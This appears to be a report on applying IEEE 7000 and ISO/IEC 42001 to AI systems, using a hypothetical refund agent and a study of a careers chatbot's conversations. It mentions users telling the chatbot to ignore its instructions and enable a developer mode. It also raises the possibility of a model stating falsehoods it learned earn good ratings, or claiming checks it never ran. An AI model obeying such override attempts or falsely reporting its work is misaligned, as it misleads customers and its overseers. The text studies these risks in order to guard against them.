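To show that it has met the "shall" sentences of IEEE 7000, an organisation relies mostly on its records, because the standard defines an audit as an independent examination of "a work product or set of work products". Going by The Art of Service's list of tasks, the records would include:

- the concept of operations, the list of stakeholders and an analysis of how much control the organisation has over the system
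- the values people raised, the ranking and the approval of it
- the ethical value requirements, with evidence that stakeholders validated them, and the system requirements that follow from each
- the design, its threats and controls, and the results of verification and validation
- the Case for Ethics

An auditor can pick any control and follow the numbers back to the person who raised the concern. If the trail stops halfway, somebody probably added the control or the value afterwards.

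The organisation sets its own thresholds. The refund agent's developer could have accepted 200 differing pairs out of 1,000 and still had a complete set of records, if the stakeholders agreed. Spiekermann and Winkler call the register objective proof of the engineers' *intent*, and suggest measuring an organisation's "ethical maturity" by how many groups of core values its design addresses. By that measure, the right-hand column of the table would count as much as the middle one.

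### Where ordinary engineering takes over

IEEE 7000 gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values and leaves that work to ordinary engineering. The method therefore assumes that engineers can build a system that meets a clear requirement.

For written code this is mostly true. A programmer writes the payment tool's check in a few lines, a colleague reads them, and a test confirms that the tool rejects a refund without a lookup. If the check fails, someone can find the faulty line and correct it.

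During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers in a language model, called weights, until the model's outputs match examples or earn a high reward. Nobody writes the model's decision rules in the way described above. A developer who wants the model to ignore tone can tell it to in the prompt, train it on examples in which calm and angry customers get equal treatment, or reward consistent decisions. Each method influences the model indirectly. The model may follow the instruction when a customer is just angry but not when one threatens to sue. It may learn a different pattern that fits the examples equally well. A reward for consistency alone would favour refusing everyone as much as treating everyone fairly. Retraining can also change behaviour that previously passed its tests, so the developer has to recheck every other threshold in the register.

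Engineers have to infer from tests whether a trained model has the feature meant to support a value. The register still links fairness to the control, but nobody can trace that link to the part of the model that makes the decision.

Ordinary software is hard to predict too. Spiekermann and Winkler report that custom code makes up less than 30% of today's software, and that ready-made modules can interact in ways that disrupt planning. A developer can also move decisions out of the model and into code, as the payment tool does. This is good practice and probably the best advice available, but it doesn't cover every decision. Someone or something still has to judge whether a blurry photo shows a broken mug, and the shop is using a language model because nobody could write rules for that.

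For the engineering side, ISO/IEC 5338, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes*, adapts the same two general engineering standards to AI and covers data engineering, continuous validation and retraining. Following its retraining process does not guarantee that retraining will have the intended effect. Developers can also work backwards from behaviour. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applied value-based engineering to conversations with a career-counselling agent to identify which values the agent undermined and link those failures to concrete characteristics of the system. For the refund agent, this would mean regularly checking real chats against the register and adding whatever the workshop missed.

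### When the supplier develops the model

IEEE 7000 requires partners who are "ready to give access to their systems", according to Spiekermann and Winkler, who admit that such partners are often hard to find. The Art of Service places this task early, in the work on the concept of operations. Neither source specifies how much access is needed. An ordinary customer account would satisfy a loose reading of the requirement, but few small companies that license a language model could meet a strict one.

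Spiekermann and Winkler let the supplier stay independent, as long as both sides recognise shared objectives and name people responsible for them. That is a lot to ask of a large supplier. The telemedicine start-up had a budget for five people and needed another company's video software. Spiekermann and Winkler conceded that the start-up might have no control over that company's security or data handling.

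The refund agent's developer is in a similar position. If the laboratory offers a fixed version of the model, some published test results and a service for further training, the developer can run its 1,000 pairs on that version. But it cannot find out whether the laboratory rewarded the model for soothing upset users, which would be the most useful thing to know about the first threat. Access to the weights would not answer that question either, since a small company could hardly work out from them how the model treats anger. Access is more useful with a cloud database, where an engineer can check whether encryption is switched on.

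Spiekermann and Winkler's remedies are to drop the supplier or build the component in-house. A small company cannot build a large language model, but it could switch to one with downloadable weights. The model would then no longer change without notice, though its training data and rewards might remain secret.

The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 is less demanding. According to the consultancy AvISO, the organisation should make sure that an AI supplier delivers "appropriate and adequate documentation". An IEEE standard on buying AI systems covers evaluating vendors, negotiating contracts and monitoring them. A contract is probably the most a small developer can get. The refund agent's developer negotiates a month's notice before the laboratory withdraws or replaces the model, and a named contact for incidents. It records the undisclosed training as a remaining risk under 2.1.1. When a new model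 arrives, the agent can't issue refunds until it has passed the paired test again.

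## What published applications of IEEE 7000 found

Most of the published evidence on IEEE 7000 comes from Spiekermann's institute at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. By 2020, a year before the standard was approved, Spiekermann and Winkler had tested value-based engineering in four case studies, including the telemedicine start-up. Much of this research concerns planning and counts the ideas people had before building anything. A 2025 study of a careers chatbot is more informative about AI systems, because the researchers read what the chatbot wrote to real users.

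### Student exercises and the telemedicine start-up

For the telemedicine start-up, the analysis identified 20 stakeholders, including elderly people without internet access and uninsured people who did not speak the national language. Innovation management students then looked for values the service might affect and found 54 distinct harms and 63 benefits (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022). The case study continued through ranking and requirements, and the start-up eventually dropped the doctors' ratings that stakeholders had warned about. The counts show that the moral questions bring up a lot of material even for a fairly simple service, but not how many of the 54 harms would have happened or how many the company prevented.

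These counts come from an earlier version of the three-product comparison that Bednar and Spiekermann published in 2023, so the two results are not independent. In the comparison, 71 master's students each planned one of three products: an app for bicycle couriers who deliver restaurant food, a smart teddy bear for young children, or the telemedicine service. They first had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and drew up a product roadmap, the plan of features that companies commonly use, by considering technology trends, competitors and what users seemed to need. After another six hours of teaching on utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, they analysed the same product using the three moral questions.

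The roadmaps contained an average of about five ideas connected to a value, such as ease of use. The moral questions added about 18 more, with averages between 16 and 19 for the three products. Students mentioned about two groups of stakeholders in the roadmaps and five more in the moral analysis. They mentioned no harms in the roadmaps, but identified an average of ten in the moral analysis.

Spiekermann and Winkler's summary of this research overstates the published results. They wrote that each "stakeholder" identified 16 to 19 values, but the participants were students, and those working on telemedicine identified values in teams. They also wrote that value-based engineering detects ten times more harms than ordinary development, but the 2023 figures were ten harms against none, which is better described as "ten more".

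The zero is also less surprising because the instructions for the moral analysis explicitly asked for harms, while those for the roadmap asked for product ideas. A planner asked only "What could go wrong?" might name several harms without knowing any moral philosophy. The comparison had no group that was asked only that question, so it can't separate the effect of moral philosophy from the effect of asking about harm.

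Every student also did the roadmap first. Bednar and Spiekermann tried to correct for this by counting a repeated idea only the first time it appeared, which worked against the moral analysis. But by the time students did the moral analysis, they had also had more teaching and more time to think about the product. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledged this and advised caution in reading their statistical tests. The same counting rule affects the comparison between the moral theories. The utilitarian question produced about nine value ideas per participant, virtue ethics six and duty ethics two or three, but duty ethics always came last, after participants had already listed the obvious ideas.

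The moral analysis produced far fewer ideas about technical values, such as IT security and ease of maintenance, than the roadmaps did, which is a reason not to replace the roadmap altogether. These values made up 62% of the value ideas in the roadmaps (roughly 180 ideas) but only 5% in the moral analysis (roughly 60). Environmental values barely appeared in either, although preserving the environment is one of the standard's seven criteria for ranking values. Bednar and Spiekermann propose combining the two approaches, and their data support this better than the claim that moral theory is what makes the difference.

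### Yoma and projects outside the university

UNICEF's Yoma platform is the best-known application by a large organisation. In a debriefing interview with Spiekermann in 2021, Yoma's chief technology officer said that value-based engineering would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system", and that he would "definitely use it again". He valued its attention to stakeholders instead of what he called the usual "founder-mentality". Spiekermann and Winkler quote the interview but do not list the steps the project completed or the features that changed.

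The officer's estimate was about how one designs a system, not how much of the platform changed, and he did not explain how he arrived at the number. It is good evidence that an experienced engineer found the method very different from normal practice and still worthwhile, but not that young people got a better platform.

Spiekermann and Winkler warn that an organisation applying the method to an existing product must be ready to invest heavily, because the analysis often leads to a different architecture. Investors also have to accept spending money on benefits to stakeholders.

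An application from outside the university comes from msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy. In an interview for IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, its head of requirements engineering, Svenja Schröder, described a project with Austria's largest private education provider to develop new business management software with an AI assistant. The consultancy held a series of workshops to identify risks early and discuss the concerns of the client's staff and their works council. Schröder reported that the workshops built trust and that the client valued being able to raise its worries openly.

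Involving a works council is a strength, because employees often have to use software that managers choose. But the interview doesn't include the number of participants, a list of values or an example of a requirement that changed, and the consultancy has an interest in presenting its work favorably. The software was still in development. The case shows that people who didn't create the method can run the workshops, but the second half of the process is mostly undocumented.

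*Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design*, a web page from Spiekermann's university, WU Vienna, names BMW and UNICEF as organisations that have "successfully tested" the standard. It doesn't describe the BMW product or the results. It also reports that a UNICEF project for young people in Africa won a Living Standards Award in 2023, that the City of Vienna included the standard in its 2023 strategy, and that Austrian Standards certified 43 professionals in the method within nine months. These facts show growing interest in the standard but little about the quality of any system, and the 43 certificates are for people, not organisations or products.

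A pilot at Wiener Stadtwerke, Vienna's public utility company, used a separate assessment scheme with criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, according to IEEE SA's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*. It is therefore not another public-service application of IEEE 7000. Assessors under that scheme start from those four topics, whereas a team using IEEE 7000 has to find out which values matter.

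None of these projects involves a defence system. No frontier AI developer appears to have published an application of IEEE 7000, though one could have used parts of the method internally. There is no public example of the process being applied to a general-purpose model during training, when the context of use is least certain.

### A careers chatbot after release

In early 2024, a large European public employment service launched a chatbot to advise people on careers and education. It was built on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and retrieved information from databases of occupations and training courses. Users soon complained publicly about false answers, gender-biased job suggestions and replies that supported malicious intentions. For *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, Spiekermann and three colleagues analysed all 16,908 of its sessions from February and March 2024, which contained 35,641 user messages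 in more than fifty languages.

The researchers used the standard's account of values, not its whole process. They called a negative value quality a "value misalignment", which is a characteristic of a reply that undermines a core value. They held no stakeholder workshops, asked no managers to rank the values, and derived no system requirements. Their work most resembles the standard's check after release, but they had no finished Value Register to compare the conversations with, so they had to work out the values from the conversations.

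#### From 16,908 sessions to 593 replies

Many of the conversations had nothing to do with careers. People asked how to make lasagne, or told the chatbot to ignore its instructions and enable a developer mode. The researchers noticed that genuine questions were more common in some kinds of session, so they kept only sessions that were in the dominant language, had more than one user message, contained none of the website's ready-made questions, and had not been restarted. This left 1,863 sessions, in which about 91% of messages were genuine.

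Next, they looked for users who had revealed something that might make them vulnerable: an illness or disability, migrant status, financial distress, pregnancy, or being a child or elderly. Three researchers met regularly to discuss unclear cases. The search left 187 sessions, about 1% of the original total, containing 593 chatbot replies.

This filtering kept the work manageable and focused it on the people whom bad advice could hurt most. However, it excluded migrants who wrote in another language, even though migrant status was one of the reasons for calling a conversation sensitive. It also excluded restarted sessions, and some people may have restarted because the chatbot had given them a bad answer. The percentages below therefore describe these 593 replies and cannot be applied to all the chatbot's users.

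#### Coding the replies

Five researchers familiar with IEEE 7000 read a random sample and drafted a codebook listing nine core values and the ways a reply could undermine each. Three coders, guided by the lead researcher, then checked every reply against all nine values. If a reply fell short, they gave it one or more labels and described the effect on the user. In the study's simplified example, a user asks whether the employment office opens on Sundays and the chatbot wrongly answers yes. The coder records the value (truthfulness), the misalignment (incorrectness) and the effect (false information about opening hours).

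The coders made 1,034 critical observations. In a joint workshop, they revised the labels, resolved disagreements and removed cases they agreed were harmless, which reduced the list to 585. One reply could lead to several observations, so a count of 585 does not mean that 585 of the 593 replies were bad.

The study lost more than two-fifths of its observations, which shows how much judgment this work involves. The coders worked on different parts of the data and settled problems through discussion, so the study didn't measure how often two people would independently give the same reply the same label. The researchers defended this choice by arguing that value judgments are subjective and that a simple agreement score can hide nuances. Their argument is reasonable, but an outside team can't tell how closely it should expect to reproduce their percentages.

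The final list contains 32 kinds of misalignment:

| Core value | Kinds of misalignment | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Attentivity | Forgetting the user's input, its own output or the flow of the conversation | Teaching suggested to someone who no longer wanted to teach |
| Helpfulness | Refusal, irrelevance, advice that does not fit the user, advice contrary to the request | No answer to a question about basic computer training |
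| Coherence | Contradictions, changes of tone, misplaced conversational cues | A greeting in the middle of a conversation |
| Constructiveness | Too few options, impractical advice, overoptimism, neglect of risks | No warning about the low chance of success as a YouTuber |
| Courtesy | Too casual, too polite, too much small talk, condescension, disinterest | "Dear Sir" to an adolescent |
| Prudence | Unfounded assumptions, mistaking a personal trait for an interest, pedantry | A career in dietetics suggested to an overweight person |
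| Sensitivity | Dismissiveness, tactlessness, tone-deafness | No reaction to the frustration in "You're not serious, are you?" |
| Truthfulness | Incorrectness, imprecision, misunderstanding | A wrong address and telephone number |
| Clarity | Unclear words, unclear sentences, too much information, too little information | An overwhelming number of follow-up questions |

Problems with attentivity were the most common, affecting 25.80% of the replies (153 of 593), and problems with clarity were the least common, at 6.07% (36). The researchers had excluded every session with just one message, which may have raised the figure for attentivity, because a chatbot can't forget what a user said earlier in a session with only one message.

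Frequency is a poor guide to importance here. The researchers described problems with truthfulness as infrequent but severe, since wrong information could affect someone's choice of career. An overly polite greeting matters much less, even if it appears often. In a full IEEE 7000 project, the ranking of values would help the employment service decide what to fix first. Without that ranking, a developer who worked down from the highest percentage might fix the chatbot's memory before its false answers.

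The study's most useful result for engineers is probably that it separated gender bias, the focus of public criticism, into several problems. If the chatbot assumed that a user interested in nursing was a woman, the researchers classed this as a failure of prudence. Suggesting unsuitable jobs was a failure of helpfulness, and addressing someone inappropriately was a failure of courtesy. The remedies also differ. A stricter prompt could correct the level of formality, while better tracking of earlier messages could reduce forgetting. Some false answers might come from the databases, and changing the language model would not fix those.

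The exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is several generations old. The researchers expected newer models to do better on some values but thought the underlying difficulties would persist. The list of misalignments should stay useful longer, since developers can check new models against it to see which problems remain.

#### What the list leaves out

Nearly all 32 kinds of misalignment concern whether a reply is accurate, useful, well phrased or appropriate to the person. Strategic deception is not on the list. The three entries under truthfulness cover false statements, statements that are only generally true, and misunderstood questions. These entries describe faults in a reply, and a coder can apply them without asking whether the falsehood served a goal the system was pursuing.

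The conversation logs would rarely have been enough to answer that question anyway. A reply with an invented telephone number reads the same whether the model guessed, copied an error from a database, or had learned that a confident answer earns a better rating. Overoptimism comes closest to a warning sign, because a system that aimed to please its users might well tell them "It's never too late!", but a system that had picked up the phrase from self-help books might say the same. The researchers would have needed experiments on the model, or at least a record of what it had retrieved, to distinguish these explanations.

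The list also has no category for helping with malicious requests, although users had complained about this. Its "refusal" category means declining a question the chatbot should have answered. The filter for genuine job-seekers may have removed many conversations containing malicious requests. Privacy is missing from the nine core values, even though people were telling the chatbot about their health and finances. The researchers coded replies, which do not show who stores a conversation or for how long.

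This is a limit of reading outputs rather than a mistake in the study. The full IEEE 7000 process would be more likely to identify privacy as a concern, because the concept of operations includes data flows and stakeholders could raise the issue. Conversely, a workshop held before launch would be unlikely to predict that the chatbot would greet people halfway through a conversation.

#### Coding the refund agent's chats

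Four months after launch, the refund agent's developer copies the chatbot study on a small scale. The Value Lead and two support workers read 600 replies to customers who mentioned illness or money trouble. In 48 of them, the agent asked for a photograph that the customer had already sent. Nobody at the workshop had thought of this, so the developer adds "customers don't have to repeat themselves" as a value quality under helpfulness.

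The readers also find 90 replies containing some version of "I've checked with the warehouse". All are polite and clear, and the customers seemed satisfied, but nobody can tell from the wording whether the replies are honest, and honesty ranks first in the shop's register. The developer therefore puts the agent's record of database queries beside each chat before the next round of coding. This takes an engineer an afternoon and lets the readers check much more.

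### The comparison nobody has made

Finding out whether IEEE 7000 leads to better products requires comparing them with products that other teams built without it. *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* (Winkler, 2023) noted that nobody had developed the same software in parallel under different value-oriented methods. Doing so would be expensive, and Winkler considered it nearly impossible to control for differences in people's skills, motivation and commitment. Researchers had instead relied on case studies, whose results may not carry over to industry.

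This criticism comes from a sympathetic source, a member of the working group whose thesis Spiekermann supervised. The thesis concludes that IEEE 7000 has the theoretical foundation and methods needed to support ethical innovation, but that only use in industry can show whether it does so.

Winkler proposed judging products' requirements so that reviewers could compare two methods before anyone writes code. A requirement has "innovative potential" if it is unusual and technically feasible. It has "ethical potential" if it is likely to benefit individuals, society, the economy, the environment and the long-term usability of the technology.

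Winkler tried this in an online experiment with an imaginary navigation app. The 293 participants, mostly students, wrote down what the app's developers should never forget. Each person saw one of five prompts, which asked about goals, needs, values as value sensitive design defines them, values as IEEE 7000 defines them, or directly for user requirements. Winkler and a second coder broke the answers down into 89 different requirements without knowing which prompt had produced them. Another 162 people rated samples of these requirements for their likely effects.

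Winkler called the results inconclusive, and they gave little support to either definition of values. People who saw the IEEE 7000 definition wrote an average of 2.2 requirements for the app's functions, compared with 3.6 from people asked directly for user requirements. The IEEE 7000 group's requirements about qualities such as reliability scored slightly higher on technical maturity than those from the "goals" group, at 5.91 against 5.76 on a seven-point scale. But the definition made no significant difference to any of the five ethical ratings.

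The experiment did not fairly test the whole method, and Winkler did not claim that it did. Participants spent about five minutes on the task, met no stakeholders and answered none of the three moral questions. It does show that replacing the word "goals" with "values" in a planning meeting is unlikely to achieve much. If IEEE 7000 works, the benefit must come from involving more people, the questions they have to answer, or the process of turning values into requirements.

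### How far to trust the results

The people who developed the method also produced most of the evidence for it. Spiekermann wrote the first drafts of the standard, is an author of the student comparison and the chatbot study, and conducted the Yoma interview. Such overlap is common with a new method, and the publications disclose these roles. The bigger concern is that the method may work best when its inventors take part.

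Winkler gives good reasons to expect this. The standard describes seven supporting roles, including a risk lead, a user advocate and a transparency manager as well as the Value Lead. Winkler thinks that only sophisticated development teams should use the method. He also considers the Value Lead's combined duties "too powerful and therefore dangerous", because the same person helps identify the values, negotiate compromises and write the record. A company whose Value Lead has two days' training may not get the same results as the researchers in Vienna.

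Bednar and Spiekermann's participants were students, but they had substantial training in computing and business, so they probably resembled junior product managers fairly closely. But their incentives were different. A product manager whose bonus depends on launching on time has reason to keep the list of harms short, whereas the students were encouraged to make it long because they earned course credit for the exercise and later sat an exam on it.

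Bednar and Spiekermann argue that the number of ideas is a useful first indicator because every value idea may matter in later steps. This is reasonable, since a team can't design against a harm it never considered. But the count gives trivial worries and serious dangers equal weight, and a list of 54 harms could make the one that matters harder to notice. The single objection to doctors' ratings makes the telemedicine case more persuasive than the length of its list does.

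The evidence supports using the moral questions and the visits to stakeholders as a cheap way to find problems early. It doesn't yet support paying for the entire process to make an AI system safer, which matters to a developer with a limited budget who has to choose between this process and, say, three more months of testing. IEEE 7000 shouldn't be singled out for criticism, though, because most development methods became popular without a controlled trial and, according to the standard itself, it "cannot guarantee" an ethical system.

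The refund agent is small enough that a controlled trial would be affordable. Ten teams could build it from the same brief, five following IEEE 7000 and five listing what could go wrong and guarding against it. Without knowing which team built which agent, testers could send all ten the same few thousand messages from honest, furious and fraudulent customers, then count the wrong payments, wrong refusals and false claims to have checked something. Ten teams would be too few to detect a small difference, but a method that changes 80% of how people design systems ought to produce a large one.

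## Setting up an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001

Unlike IEEE 7000, which deals with the design of one system at a time, ISO/IEC 42001 deals with the organisation. A single management system can cover every AI product a company builds, sells or uses. The standard's requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which fill about twelve pages. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits them into 159 obligations that an auditor could check separately.

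The clause numbers and much of the wording match ISO's other management standards, such as those for quality and information security. The clauses follow the usual cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. ISO/IEC state that the order of the clauses does not imply an order of work, but following it is practical because most tasks use the results of earlier ones. For clauses 7 to 10, the records in the table come from a list in *ISO 42001* by Gierl (2026), who works for the certification firm Schellman.

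| Clause | Task | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fix the scope and the organisation's role; identify interested parties | Scope statement |
| 5 | Set a policy and assign responsibilities | AI policy; list of responsibilities |
| 6.1.1–6.1.2 | Set risk criteria and assess risks | Risk assessment, often kept as a risk register |
| 6.1.3 | Treat the risks | Statement of Applicability; treatment plan; management's approval of the remaining risks |
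| 6.1.4 | Assess impacts on people and society | Impact assessment |
| 6.2 | Set objectives | Objectives, with plans for measuring them |
| 7 | Provide people, skills and other resources | Evidence of competence and training |
| 8 | Run the planned processes and controls | Operating records; results of repeated assessments |
| 9 | Monitor, audit internally and review | Monitoring results; internal audit reports; review records |
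| 10 | Correct what went wrong | Corrective action records |

### Scope, role and interested parties

The organisation first identifies the internal and external issues that affect its AI work, such as laws, contracts, competitors and its own culture. It considers the intended purpose of its AI systems and determines its role in relation to them. A note in the standard lists possible roles, including provider, producer, customer and partner, and one organisation can hold several. For example, the refund agent's developer is a customer of the laboratory that licenses the model, and also the producer and provider of the agent.

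An organization's role affects which risks deserve the most attention. According to Gierl, a provider concentrates on the system, including its training data, changes in performance over time and resistance to attack, while a user concentrates on how much it depends on the system's outputs and how little the supplier discloses. The refund agent's developer has to consider both sets of risks.

The scope statement then sets the boundaries of the management system. A company may leave out a product or a department as long as it has considered the issues and requirements it identified. Anyone who relies on the management system should therefore check that it covers the product they use.

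In ISO/IEC 42001, an "interested party" is a stakeholder, including anyone who only perceives themselves to be affected. The organisation determines which parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address, but this clause does not oblige it to speak to any of them. A manager could list the couriers' requirement that they not be blamed without evidence, without consulting any couriers, and then decide not to address it. Under IEEE 7000, stakeholder representatives answer the moral questions themselves and later check the ethical value requirements. ISO/IEC's risk guidance recommends but does not require dialogue with diverse groups, who can help define fairness and identify where automated decisions need human oversight. A developer that has already followed IEEE 7000 can reuse its Value Register here and will have better evidence than the clause requires.

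### Policy, responsibilities and objectives

Top management, meaning the people who direct the organisation at the highest level, must set an AI policy. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continually improving the management system. It does not have to mention honesty, safety or any other particular value.

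Management also assigns responsibility for making sure the AI management system conforms to the standard and for reporting on the system's performance. One person can do both, and in a company of eight people, that person may well be one of the engineers who built the agent.

The AI objectives must be consistent with the policy. The clause on them is short, but they matter because the organisation identifies its risks in relation to them.

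### Assessing risks

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad. Before assessing risks, the organisation establishes criteria to help it distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The standard contains no criteria of its own. Dhiman (2026) points out in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the standard leaves the definition of an unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

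The organisation then designs an assessment process with these steps:

1. Identify risks that help or hinder the organisation in achieving its AI objectives.
2. Assess what would happen to the organisation, to individuals and to societies if each risk materialised.
3. Assess the realistic likelihood of each risk, where this applies.
4. Determine the level of each risk and compare it with the criteria.
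5. Decide which risks to treat first.

Repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". A company therefore cannot change its method every year to hide an inconvenient risk, though it can still revise its criteria.

The first step can miss harms that don't threaten an objective. Suppose the refund agent's only objective is to answer 90% of customers within a minute. A wrong refusal sent after ten seconds doesn't threaten that objective, so a team that reads the step literally might never list it as a risk. The second step covers harm to individuals, but only from risks the team has already identified.

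The clause also doesn't mention how independently a system acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that clause 6.1.2 makes the "degree of autonomy" a factor in the risk assessment, but the phrase does not appear in the clause. A competent team would consider autonomy anyway when assessing an agent that can make payments.

### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds

Many subclauses of ISO/IEC 23894 only refer the reader to ISO 31000, the general standard it builds on, so a developer needs both documents. The additions for AI include:

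- The board or other governing body sets the overall appetite for risk and delegates the assessment to managers.
- The organisation keeps an inventory of where it develops or uses AI.
- Each AI project has its own narrowly scoped risk process, and managers pass lessons from it up to the rest of the organisation.
- The organisation can compare the risks of an AI system with those of the system it replaces.
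- The organisation keeps up with new research findings and looks for risks it did not know about.

ISO/IEC also warn that ready-made tools and platforms let people build AI systems without fully understanding the technology or its pitfalls. Many small companies that build on a licensed language model are in this position. The annexes list common objectives and sources of risk, and map the risk management process onto the stages of a system's life.

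The advice to keep up with research is probably the most valuable for AI safety, because developers who follow it will learn about new kinds of failure. But a company that doesn't keep up with research can still meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 if its assessment process is in order.

### Assessing impacts on people and society

The AI system impact assessment partly makes up for a weakness in the risk assessment, because it starts from the people affected instead of the organisation's objectives. The organisation must determine how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must consider the technical and social setting and the applicable jurisdictions, and document the result.

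The organisation then has to "consider" the result in its risk assessment. If the impact assessment finds that wrong refusals hurt customers who are short of money, the team has to consider this harm but may still conclude that the risk is acceptable. The organisation can share the result with interested parties where appropriate, and it decides who they are.

Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 sets out this task in less than a page. Annex A adds four controls on impact assessment, with guidance in Annex B, and ISO/IEC 42005 devotes a whole document to the subject. About a third of the main text from ISO/IEC covers the process: when to carry out an assessment, who is responsible, who approves it, and how to monitor and review it afterwards. The rest covers what to write down. The headings include:

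- the system's capabilities, purpose, intended uses and unintended uses
- its data, algorithms and models
- the places and languages in which people will use it
- the people it affects directly, and other interested parties
- benefits and harms, system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse
- measures to address the harms and benefits

Annexes provide two useful prompts, a taxonomy of harms and benefits and an example template. For example, the heading on languages might lead the refund agent's developer to check whether people who write in their second language are refused more often.

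Part of the guidance in ISO/IEC 42005 covers thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses and scales for rating impacts. The organisation sets these itself, as it does its risk criteria. The standard therefore helps a developer overlook fewer impacts, but the developer still decides how much harm is acceptable.

### Treating risks and the Statement of Applicability

For each risk that needs treatment, the organisation chooses an option, such as reducing or avoiding the risk, and determines the controls it needs. It then compares those controls with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any necessary ones. Dhiman counts 38 controls in Annex A under nine objectives. The table groups them using the names in a crosswalk from NIST, the US standards agency, between NIST's own risk framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001.

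| Subject | Number | What the controls cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | The policy, its fit with other policies, its review |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles; reporting of concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Documentation of resources; data; tools; computing; people |
| Impacts | 4 | The assessment process and its documentation; effects on individuals and groups; effects on society |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Objectives and processes for responsible development; seven controls on particular stages and records |
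| Data | 5 | Development data, acquisition, quality, provenance, preparation |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | User documentation, external reporting, incidents, other information |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Processes and objectives for responsible use; intended use |
| Third parties | 3 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers, customers |

Annex A is only a reference list, so the organisation can add its own controls. The list is about four pages long, and the guidance on it in Annex B is about 25.

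The Statement of Applicability records the outcome, listing the necessary controls and justifying each inclusion and exclusion. Under a note to its definition, it must also reflect all identified risks and the controls that address them. According to Gierl, auditors usually start with this document. The organisation also writes a treatment plan, and designated managers must approve both the plan and the remaining risks.

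An honest exclusion can still leave a gap. For example, a developer that licenses its model could exclude the control on data provenance because it collected none of the training data, even though the model was trained on data that someone else collected. A careful developer would include the control on suppliers and use it to request information about that data.

An organisation may also exclude a control because its risk assessment found the control unnecessary. The assessment depends on the organisation's own risk criteria, so lenient criteria make fewer controls necessary. The organisation then justifies the exclusions in its Statement of Applicability by citing the assessment. Someone who reads only the Statement may find every justification sound even if the criteria, which are in a different document, are too lenient.

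### Seven controls on the AI system life cycle

Seven of the controls cover a system from its first specification to the logs it produces in use. A developer of AI products would struggle to justify excluding any of them.

*Requirements and specification.* The organisation must specify and document requirements for new AI systems and for major changes to existing ones, but it decides what those requirements are. They could include ethical value requirements from IEEE 7000, or cover only speed and cost.

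*Design and development records.* The organisation must document the design and development of the system, based on its objectives and requirements. The control doesn't specify how detailed the record must be. For the refund agent, it could explain why the step that decides on a refund never sees the customer's message, or it could just name the model and the programming language.

*Verification and validation.* Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it is suitable for its intended use. The organisation must define and document how it does both, with criteria for using these measures. It chooses the tests, the test data and the pass mark. The control itself wouldn't prevent a developer from testing the agent only on polite messages. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft specification on testing, gives more detailed guidance on formal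 methods (mathematical checks of a system's properties), simulation and evaluation.

*Deployment.* The organisation must write a deployment plan and make sure the system meets the appropriate requirements before release. Of the seven controls, this one comes closest to being able to block a release. But the organisation decides which requirements are "appropriate", so if the system keeps failing a test, the organisation can stop requiring it for release and make it a target for the next version.

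*Operation and monitoring.* The organisation must define and document what the system needs while in use, including monitoring, repairs, updates and support. It chooses what to measure, how often, and which results require action, so a lenient auditor might accept a monthly report that nobody has to act on.

*Technical documentation.* The organisation must determine what technical documentation users, partners, authorities and other relevant groups each need, and provide it in a suitable form. Because the supplier makes this judgement, a laboratory could conform without telling the refund agent's developer how it rewarded the model during training, if it concluded that business customers don't need to know.

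*Event logs.* The organisation must decide in which phases of the life cycle to keep event logs, "but at the minimum when the AI system is in use", as Aviso Consultancy words it. This is one of the few firm minimums in the list. The control does not specify which events to log, how long to keep the logs or who reads them. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft standard on AI system logging, which could settle some of these questions for developers who adopt it.

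All seven controls require the developer to make a decision and write it down, though the decision can be a poor one. Writing it down is still useful, because many software teams have never recorded what would stop a release, and a team that has to do so may discover that its members disagree.

### Running, checking and correcting

Clause 7, on support, requires the organisation to provide resources, make sure that people whose work affects its AI are competent, and make staff aware of the policy. Clause 8 requires it to run the processes it planned and to repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes. For the refund agent, a new version of the licensed model should count as a significant change.

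Clause 9 requires the organisation to monitor and measure performance, audit itself against the standard and its own rules, and have top management review the results. The internal auditor must be objective and impartial, and can be an employee or an outsider working on the organisation's behalf. A very small company will probably need an outsider, since everyone on its staff has worked on the product.

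As IAPP noted, the organisation is free to decide what it monitors and measures. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) gives an example from TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain company that applied ISO/IEC 42001 to an AI assistant for its own staff. The monitoring system it was developing included usage indicators and broke interactions down by department, job title, individual user and type of question. These figures show who uses the assistant and for what, but not whether its answers are right. The company sensibly described them as a starting point for other measures of performance and safety, but a company that tracked only usage could still say that it monitors its system.

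When the organisation fails to meet a requirement, clause 10 requires it to deal with the failure and consider how to remove the cause. Suppose an internal audit finds that the refund agent's developer released a version without running its documented tests. Running the tests late corrects the failure for that release, while a corrective action would change the release process so that nobody can skip them again.

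A wrong answer to a customer isn't automatically a failure to conform. If the developer accepts a certain error rate and the agent stays within it, the management system is working as designed.

### A line in the refund agent's risk register

The developer wants to know how often the agent refuses refunds that customers are owed. Two experienced support workers re-examine 2,000 past claims and agree on the right answer to each. The agent refuses 150 of these claims, 12 of them wrongly.

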